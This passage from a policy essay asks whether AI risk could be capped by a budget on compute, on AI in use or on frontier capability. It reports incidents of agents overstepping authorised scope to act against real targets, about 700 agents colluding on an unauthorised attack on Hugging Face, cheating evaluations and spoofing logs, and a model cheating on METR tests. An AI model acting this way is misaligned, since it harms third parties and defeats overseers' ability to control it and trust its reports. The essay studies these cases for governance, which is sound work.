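| The 2024 study | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1–50 | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 times | 2–50 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2–200 | 1.3 × 10²² |

The last column assumes that each rate holds for three years and applies equally to large and small runs. Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt this. The estimates also cover different periods and stages of training. Even so, the central figures differ by a factor of more than 800 after three years. A regulator who wanted to prevent developers from reaching a known capability would have to lower the compute ceiling every year without knowing whether to halve it or divide it by 20.

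### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to correct this. It multiplies the FLOP in a training run by the efficiency gained since some base year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If methods have become six times as efficient since 2025, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 6 × 10²⁶ in 2025 terms. The same amount of effective compute should then produce about the same capability in any year. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler consider it a highly promising measure for regulators.

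The repair gives up the main attraction of compute, which is that people can count it directly. Meters and invoices show how many FLOP a company used, but nothing in a data centre shows how efficient its methods are. Researchers have to infer that from the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the usual model, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

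C = A × T

Nobody observes A, so researchers calculate it as C ÷ T, the capability score divided by training compute. Effective compute is A × T, so substituting this value for A cancels T and leaves C. A regulator who used effective compute would therefore be testing what models can do and reporting the result in FLOP.

The score also depends on choices made in calculating it. The Institute for Law & AI article notes that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and that whoever does so must choose a measure of performance. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of comparison model matters as much. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers with one further efficiency improvement. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but is always twice as efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers.

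If gains depend on scale, multiplying the two quantities is wrong in any case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Under this formula, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing. An efficiency figure measured on the largest runs would therefore badly overstate what a small developer could do.

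Developers don't all have the same methods either. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leading companies may keep some advances secret or use techniques that work only with their own models and hardware. Two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at rival companies could then amount to quite different levels of effective compute, and a regulator would need to know each company's trade secrets to compare them.

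### If the large runs stopped

A carbon budget relies on the zero emissions commitment being small, meaning that warming roughly stops when emissions do. The corresponding question for AI is how much further capability would rise if developers stopped making training runs larger.

Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would still rise a long way if training compute were held fixed. The capability of leading models has increased by about 0.55 points a year on their scale. They calculate that better methods and data alone would add about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. That is a little over half the present pace, and at that rate models would gain as much as they did from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 about every two years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes a similar split, with half of recent progress coming from compute and half from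 software.

The 0.3 points come from a period when training compute was growing fast, so progress might slow if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially if most of the gains depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives this view some support, reporting that some advances bring little benefit, or even worsen performance, until developers scale them up. Researchers might not recognise such advances if they could only run small experiments.

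There are also reasons to expect progress to continue without larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have produced methods suited to large runs because runs were getting larger. If runs stopped growing, researchers could work on methods that do more with the same compute. Epoch AI's newsletter observes that capabilities improved, probably because of better data, over a recent year in which training compute grew little.

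There is also no obvious point at which software would stop improving. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could eventually be worth another 12 orders of magnitude of compute. It compares a person's lifetime of learning, at about 10²⁴ FLOP, with a hypothetical future model that needs 10²⁹, then adds several orders of magnitude because people learn from limited data with imperfect brains. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the figure is little more than an informed guess. At a sixfold gain each year, software would take about 15 years to improve that much.

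Even under a complete ban on large training runs, developers could improve existing models with little additional compute. Post-training covers everything they do to a model after pre-training, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use tools. According to the Institute for Law & AI article, current post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A model trained just under a compute ceiling could therefore perform like one trained well above it.

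People can also get more from a model by using more compute each time they run it, which is called inference scaling. The model might reason at length before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best one. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this threatens any policy based on training compute, because users could raise a model below a threshold to the level of those above it. Performance tends to plateau, however, and a model at the level of GPT-4 couldn't make good use of 100,000 times as much inference without a lot of further research. Ord also considers adding inference to the threshold, but then a model's status would depend on how each customer used it.

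Even training and inference compute together don't determine what a model can do. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, run by ARC Prize, tests whether models can work out how to complete unfamiliar game-like environments. The model acts through a harness, software that passes it information about the game and manages what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories so that it can reuse past work.

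Astra's training compute was the same in both tests, and the better result didn't come from spending more on inference, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the other $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that two changes to the harness had tripled the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are scores on one kind of puzzle, and other tasks may depend much less on how a model stores its notes. But an estimate of Astra's ability based on its training FLOP, or on one set of test results, could have been far off.

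Stopping large runs also lets a compute overhang build up. This is the gap between the compute developers use for training and the much larger amount they could use if they chose to or if a limit ended. Suppose a cap holds every run at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years while the compute available for a single run grows fourfold a year. When the cap ends, a developer can immediately train with 64 times as much. That adds about 0.7 points on the scale of Ho and colleagues, more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, in addition to any gains from better methods during those years.

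Carbon dioxide has no such overhang, because a country that emits nothing for ten years can't then release ten years of emissions in a month. The overhang in compute might be smaller than in the example, since companies may buy fewer chips if they can't use them for large runs, but they would still want many for inference. One proposal is to let the cap rise slightly faster than chips improve, so that the gap gradually closes. That might make sudden jumps less likely, but a cap that rises on a schedule limits the speed of development and, unlike a carbon budget, never runs out.

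### A filter can tolerate errors that a budget cannot

Some governments already use training compute to decide which models need closer attention, and many policy proposals would do the same, but this practice is disputed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who wrote in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

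Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models that might be dangerous, which regulators then examine more closely, including by testing what they can do. Compute suits this first step because it is easy to count and roughly follows capability. They don't claim that a threshold is enough by itself.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Hooker is right that a given number of FLOP doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk, and the estimates of algorithmic progress strengthen her case. Compute can still work as a filter if someone checks the models it selects, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold loses some time and money on tests. A budget would treat the FLOP themselves as the danger, without that check, so an error in converting FLOP into risk would become an error in the estimate of how much training the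 world could safely do.

The filter misses small, specialised models, some of which can be dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known biochemical agents. In some fields training takes so little compute that no practical threshold would catch the models.

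A fixed threshold also covers more models as large training runs become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of them will have passed 10²⁶. If regulators can't examine that many, they can raise the threshold, provided tests have shown that the models just above it are safe. Raising the ceiling of a budget on the same evidence would make less sense, because finding that 100 models of a certain size are harmless doesn't show how many more FLOP the world can safely use, especially if the next developer uses them all in a single run.

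## Can the amount of AI in use be the quantity?

A trained model that nobody runs can't spread disinformation, break into a computer or take anyone's job. This suggests measuring how much AI people use rather than how much computation went into training it. The amount in use could mean the computing capacity installed in data centres, the number of AI systems running and what they have permission to do, or the share of society's work and decisions that people have handed over to AI. These can change separately. A bank could double its computing capacity to answer more customer questions without giving its systems new permissions, or it could let an existing system approve loans without adding capacity.

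### Installed computing capacity

Capacity is the easiest of these to count. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would have the same computing power. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis, gives a world total of 20.2 million at the end of March 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months.

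Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Finding the chips is harder than estimating how many exist. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, which uses satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the estimates count chips that manufacturers have sold or delivered. This cumulative total includes chips that no longer work, but at present it is close to the working total because most of the chips are new. With 3.3-fold growth each year, chips more than three years old make up about 3% of all the capacity ever sold, and chips more than five years old about 0.3%. Even if every chip failed after three years, the March figure would fall only from 20.2 million to about 19.6 million.

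The difference would become large if sales stopped growing. If companies bought 10 million H100-equivalents every year and each chip lasted five years, installed capacity would level off at 50 million, however long the buying continued. Installed capacity is therefore a current stock, like methane in the air, and limiting it wouldn't cap the total number of chips the world could ever make.

Capacity is also a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading AI companies. A chip that recommends videos counts as much as one running a system that can move money. If a developer installs a more capable model on the same chips, the risk may change while the capacity stays the same.

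### What the systems have permission to do

A count of running systems comes closer to the source of harm, but it would have to include what each system is allowed to do. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on artificial general intelligence by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes capability, which is how well a system can solve a given task, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Unlike capability, power depends on where people put the system and what they let it do. For instance, however capable an AI system is, it can't replace a medical researcher if nobody allows it to run large experiments on patients.

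Two copies of one model can pose very different risks. One might summarise documents for an employee to check, while the other sends emails, buys supplies and edits software without anyone's approval. Counting each copy as one unit of AI would ignore this difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor make permissions part of a broader view that they call "AI as normal technology", which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates. They argue that a more capable model affects society only after companies turn it into useful products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so policy should concentrate on deployment.

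They give some evidence that adoption is slow. Hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching users to them automatically. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

The main reply comes from people who expect AI to speed up its own development. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important obstacles lie outside the technology, so a better technical design can't remove them. Their answer is strongest for hospitals and courts, where people decide what a system may do. It is weaker if a system can gain access nobody meant to give it, or if AI becomes able to do much of the work of adoption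 itself.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the amount of AI in use doesn't support a budget. They think the harm from each system depends on decisions people can change, such as whether someone has to approve its actions. They also think the effects of technology on society are hard to predict, and say that even if AI's capabilities stayed as they are, its social impact three to five years from now would be "anyone's guess". They recommend resilience, meaning that institutions should be able to react quickly to unforeseen harms. A regulator who can't predict the harm from today's systems has no basis for calculating how many more would be safe.

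### Damage that builds up, and damage that heals

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that small disruptions weaken society until a shock brings it down. She calls this "structurally akin" to the rise in greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but together they can change the climate irreversibly. She also compares it to the build-up of nuclear weapons, where each addition slightly raises international tension.

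The disruptions come from many different AI systems and spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military. As they spread, society loses some of its ability to correct itself, and each new disruption becomes more likely to add to the instability.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and years of deepfakes and surveillance have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people no longer trust one another enough to organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario shows how such a collapse could happen, but she doesn't estimate how likely it is.

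The greenhouse comparison is weakest when it comes to repair. Kasirzadeh's own diagram of accumulating damage has a zigzag line, to allow for partial recoveries along the way. A simple model, which isn't hers, shows how much difference these make. Let D be the damage to society on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is collapse, and suppose that institutions repair it at this rate:

repair per year = 0.4 × D × (1 − D ÷ 100)

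Repair is fastest at a damage level of 50, when it removes 10 points a year. It is slower when damage is low because there is little to repair, and slower when damage is high because the institutions that would do the repairing no longer work well.

If AI adds 8 points of damage a year, D rises to about 28 and stays there, because repair then matches the new damage. Society survives a century of this, though AI has added 800 points in total. If AI adds 12 points a year, repair never catches up, and society collapses after about 26 years, when AI has added only about 310 points. The smaller total does far more harm because it arrives faster. A sudden shock can also overwhelm repair. If the society that had settled at 28 suffered another 45 points at once, the damage would keep growing.

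The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies wherever institutions can keep up with slow damage but not fast damage. A limit would then have to restrict the rate of disruption and the size of any single shock, because no cumulative total would separate safe histories from unsafe ones.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly disruption can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would last, because most economies and supply chains recovered.

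### Handing over work and decisions

The amount of AI in use could matter even if no system malfunctioned. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies simply by replacing themselves with AI that works as intended.

They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and workers can spend because employers need them. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs people willing to serve in the police.

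If AI replaces that work, companies and governments have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so can act more independently of them. AI systems may also pursue profit or power more effectively than people do where institutions already reward this at the public's expense. The effects spread because companies can use their wealth to influence politics, and governments can use AI to influence culture. In the worst case, people can no longer obtain basic necessities even though the economy is growing.

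Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Attempts to fix one problem can worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but their income now comes from a government that no longer needs them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is the main reply to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. Jedlička objects that they include feedback that makes the harm worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. People organise, strike, pass laws and reject technologies, so a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through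 it.

This criticism is fair, though it somewhat overstates what the scenarios omit. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop the problem even if they noticed it, because those who refuse to use AI may lose out to those who do, and AI-run security forces could make protest ineffective. The disagreement is largely about timing, since opposition is more likely to work while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička shows that resistance could change the course of events, but doesn't show that it would come early enough or succeed.

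His alternative makes a budget even harder to set. He defines a "social singularity" as a break in social life caused by people expecting transformative AI, whether or not it has arrived. If people became violent because they feared losing their jobs, serious harm could occur while the amount of AI in use was still small. The same amount might do little harm in a country where people trusted their government to manage the change.

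Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure how much people have handed over to AI, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of popular books, films and other content they create. Tracking each of these would be useful, but they don't combine into one total, because letting AI decide 10% of court cases and letting it write 10% of advertisements would not contribute equally to a loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the critical thresholds lie and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

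Chin concludes that much of the work of managing this kind of risk would have to happen after AI systems are developed, by controlling how society adopts them and making sure that people can still meet their needs. A limit on the number of systems wouldn't do either.

### A failure rate times the number of runs

The best case for a budget based on use comes from ordinary accidents. Suppose that every time people run an AI system on a task, there is a small chance of an incident. Then:

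expected incidents = rate per run × number of runs

If one run in a million causes an incident, 10 million runs cause about ten. A government willing to accept ten incidents could divide that number by the rate and get a budget of 10 million runs, much as climate scientists divide the allowed warming by the TCRE. This works if the rate is known and stays about the same from one run to the next.

The *Incident Report* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026 shows how hard it is to find such a rate. AISI was testing AI agents, models that work through many steps and use software tools with little human help. Each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations, 19 actions in total. The most serious attempts failed,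 and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

The 8% rate can't be multiplied by a million ordinary runs to predict 80,000 incidents, because it comes from AISI's test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The task was difficult, and in some runs the agent treated it as impossible without going beyond its intended scope because of mistakes in the instructions. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way. AISI says that it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other conditions, and that the models aren't commercially available in the configurations it tested.

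The rate also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so nine of the ten runs must have involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

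The 8% is therefore an average that depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the same calculation would have given a rate more than two and a half times as high. The rates for each model are also uncertain, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left material online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used it. AISI reports that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. Treating them as the result of ten independent runs would exaggerate how well the test measures frequency.

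Runs can also fail together without any contact between them. Copies of a model share the same weights, so an instruction or situation that makes one copy fail may make the others fail too. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year, and there is practically no chance that 500 do. But if a shared flaw makes all the copies fail whenever one does, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail and a 99% chance that none do.

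The expected number of failures is ten a year in both cases, but the danger is very different if society can cope with ten failures and not with 1,000 at once. Multiplying the rate by the number of runs gives the right average but doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe. Real copies fall between these extremes because they work on different tasks and with different permissions.

The AISI incident also qualifies the claim that risk arises in deployment, because it happened during a test rather than in a product on sale. AISI concludes that capable agents in research settings can cause harm when they go beyond their authorised task. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent internet access already puts it to use, and that AISI could have withheld that access. But then a measure of AI in use has to include what developers and testers run internally, which sales figures and customer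 numbers don't cover.

### When agents work together

A larger incident in July 2026 suggests that the number of agents can matter in a way that multiplication doesn't capture. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on several of the models OpenAI was testing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

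*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a hack that AI agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board, which nobody had authorised. Two METR staff members and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

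Communication let the agents build on one another's work. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation, and that they then cooperated for days to get their cheating accepted. Isolated agents would each have had to find such a method themselves, but a shared board could make one agent's success available to all of them.

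The number of possible connections between agents also grows much faster than the number of agents. Twelve agents can form 66 pairs, whereas 1,200 can form 719,400, about 10,900 times as many. The risk needn't grow at that rate, since most pairs may never exchange anything useful. But a count of running systems would be the same for 1,200 agents that can share their work as for 100 separate groups of twelve, even though the two cases are clearly different.

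The incident doesn't establish how many agents such an attack requires. No comparison shows what 12 or 120 of them would have done in the same conditions, and a small group of very capable agents might have been enough. But the incident is evidence that interaction between agents can matter, which is a problem for a budget that assigns a fixed amount of harm to each system.

Measuring past harm is difficult too. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An incident rate based on logs is only as accurate as the logs, which capable agents may be able to alter.

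### What lasts after the systems stop

A developer can switch off a running system. When AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert, the number of those agents in use fell to zero. If the danger came only from systems in operation, it would call, as with methane, for a lasting limit rather than a finite total. That limit would apply to how many systems run at once and what they can do.

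Some effects last longer than the systems that cause them. AISI had to work with the software platform GitHub to remove material that an agent had left there. Money that an agent loses or information it makes public may be impossible to recover. These effects can add up, but they vary too much between incidents for every hour of use to be given the same weight.

Dependence on AI is a stronger candidate for something that persists. Companies can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas people need years of training to become experts. An employer could therefore replace a department with AI in months but need a decade to rebuild it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that skills may start to disappear even before AI can replace them. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will spend less on teaching them. The resulting shortage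 gives employers another reason to use AI.

This is a plausible way for dependence to accumulate, but Kulveit and colleagues support it with reasoning about incentives and historical comparisons, not measurements of lost skills. They note that workers' share of US economic output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century despite repeated waves of automation, which shows little displacement so far. They think AI could break this pattern because earlier machines took over particular tasks, while AI may eventually do almost any mental work better than people. That would be a reason to expect a change, but the stable share doesn't show that one has begun.

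Researchers could use the proposed measures to tell whether people were handing more decisions to AI each year. To find out whether the resulting dependence lasts, they would also have to study organisations that stopped using AI and see how long their staff took to recover the skills. If recovery took two years, dependence would behave like a short-lived pollutant. But if nobody was left who could teach the work, dependence might last for generations, which would make it much more like carbon dioxide.

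Lasting dependence would also make stopping dangerous. When people stop emitting carbon dioxide, warming roughly stops too. But if a country had handed its power grid, hospitals and tax office to AI, and had few people left who could run them, switching the systems off on reaching some limit could cause the collapse the limit was meant to prevent. The country would first have to train people to take over, and keep using AI while it did.

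## Can the capability of the most advanced systems be the quantity?

Frontier capability tracks the danger more closely than computing power or the number of systems running does. If a developer learns to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the FLOP count falls but the model can do just as much damage. People who fear an AI catastrophe mostly fear what a system might become able to do, such as design a pandemic virus or shut down a power grid. But a capability budget requires a way to measure capability as a number.

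### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks don't stay useful for long enough. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks to be told apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI works out which are harder by comparing the scores of models tested on more than one. A model that does well on the harder benchmarks gets a higher ECI.

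The method comes from Ho and colleagues. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and a curve relates the two:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The parameter s describes how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. Software then fits C, D and s to all the known scores at once.

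In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and about 126 for the original GPT-4. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

These numbers have no natural zero. In the formula, Epoch AI could add 100 to every C and every D without changing the differences between them, so every predicted score would stay the same. Doubling all the values and halving s would also leave the scores unchanged. GPT-5's value is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the scale of Ho and colleagues and 19% higher on the ECI, but neither percentage is meaningful, because each depends on where the zero was set. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and translates it into expected benchmark scores.

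An arbitrary zero wouldn't rule out a budget, since the Celsius scale has one too and climate scientists work with differences in temperature. The more serious problem is that nobody has established how much harm one more point on the ECI brings. Even the effect of a point on test scores varies. In Epoch AI's data, one version of GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and one version of GPT-5 mini has 142.0. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they scored 8% and 19%. A gap of about three points came with more than double the score there, but the same gap would hardly matter on a test where both models scored close to 100%.

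### METR's time horizon

METR's scale uses a more familiar unit. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, and the model usually finishes much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form, where t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon:

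chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

The constant β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. The curve averages over a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

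METR has too few long tasks to measure the leading models reliably. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set. When a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, the results don't show where it would begin to fail, so an upper limit is hard to set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated so often. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

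The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours might then be anything from 7 to 37 hours. This matters much more for enforcing a 16-hour limit than for forecasting progress, because a factor of 2.3 is only about five months of growth if horizons double every four months.

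The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In the refitted model, difficulty barely changes between 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

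In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge part of the difficulty, which is that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

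Results from ordinary work are just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to serve models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those seen in real work at OpenAI and Google. His comparison mixes different kinds of task, so the ratio is uncertain, but even a much smaller gap would leave a regulator unsure which horizon to limit.

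### Why developers' contributions don't add up

METR is clear that the hours spent on separate tasks don't add up to a longer task. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. In a long task, each step depends on earlier ones, such as when repairing a complicated program in which every fix reveals another fault. Ten models with 16-hour horizons are therefore not equivalent to one model with a 160-hour horizon.

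The frontier is a running maximum. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* uses that term for a chart of METR's results, which plots the longest horizon any model has reached by each date. A new model moves the line only if it beats all the earlier ones. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that in late November 2026 the leading models, run at comparable settings, tied at 62 on another composite scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Only the first company to reach 62 raised the frontier.

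If governments capped that index at 65, any number of companies could keep building models that score 62, while a single company could use up the remaining three points with its next model.

A second model at 62 may still make the world more dangerous, in ways that a ceiling on frontier capability doesn't account for. It gives another company's staff and customers access to the same abilities, and it gives thieves another place to steal them from.

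Outsiders may not know where the frontier is, either, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The acceleration is much easier to see when unreleased models are included. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check the estimate.

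### What developers can't take back

Frontier capability does share one important property with carbon dioxide, which is that it lasts. A company can withdraw a closed model, which customers reach only through the company's computers, but not an open model, whose weights (its adjustable numbers) it has published for anyone to download. Copies of an open model may be on thousands of machines within days, and their owners don't have to give them up.

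Methods are even harder to withdraw. Published techniques remain available, researchers take what they know to their next employer, and later developers know that someone has already succeeded. If every copy of a leading model disappeared, rebuilding it would probably cost much less than building it did.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, put its own V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If the gap is four months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January would be in a downloadable one by about May. Since METR's horizons also double about every four months, the best open model would have roughly half the horizon of the best closed one.

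The lag is an average for general ability, so a particular skill could spread faster or more slowly. A small group that downloads a leading model also still needs a lot of expensive chips to run it. But the estimate suggests that governments have months, not years, in which they could reverse a new capability by asking one company to withdraw a product.

For a budget, however, contributions must add up as well as last. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 still warms the planet, on top of what people emit today. An open model from 2024 also still exists, but it adds almost nothing to the capability of the most advanced systems now that there is a much better one.

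### Gradual progress and sudden completion

A ceiling on capability would be easier to set if harm rose smoothly as models improved, because small early harms would warn of larger ones. AISI's tests of hacking ability show why harm may not rise smoothly.

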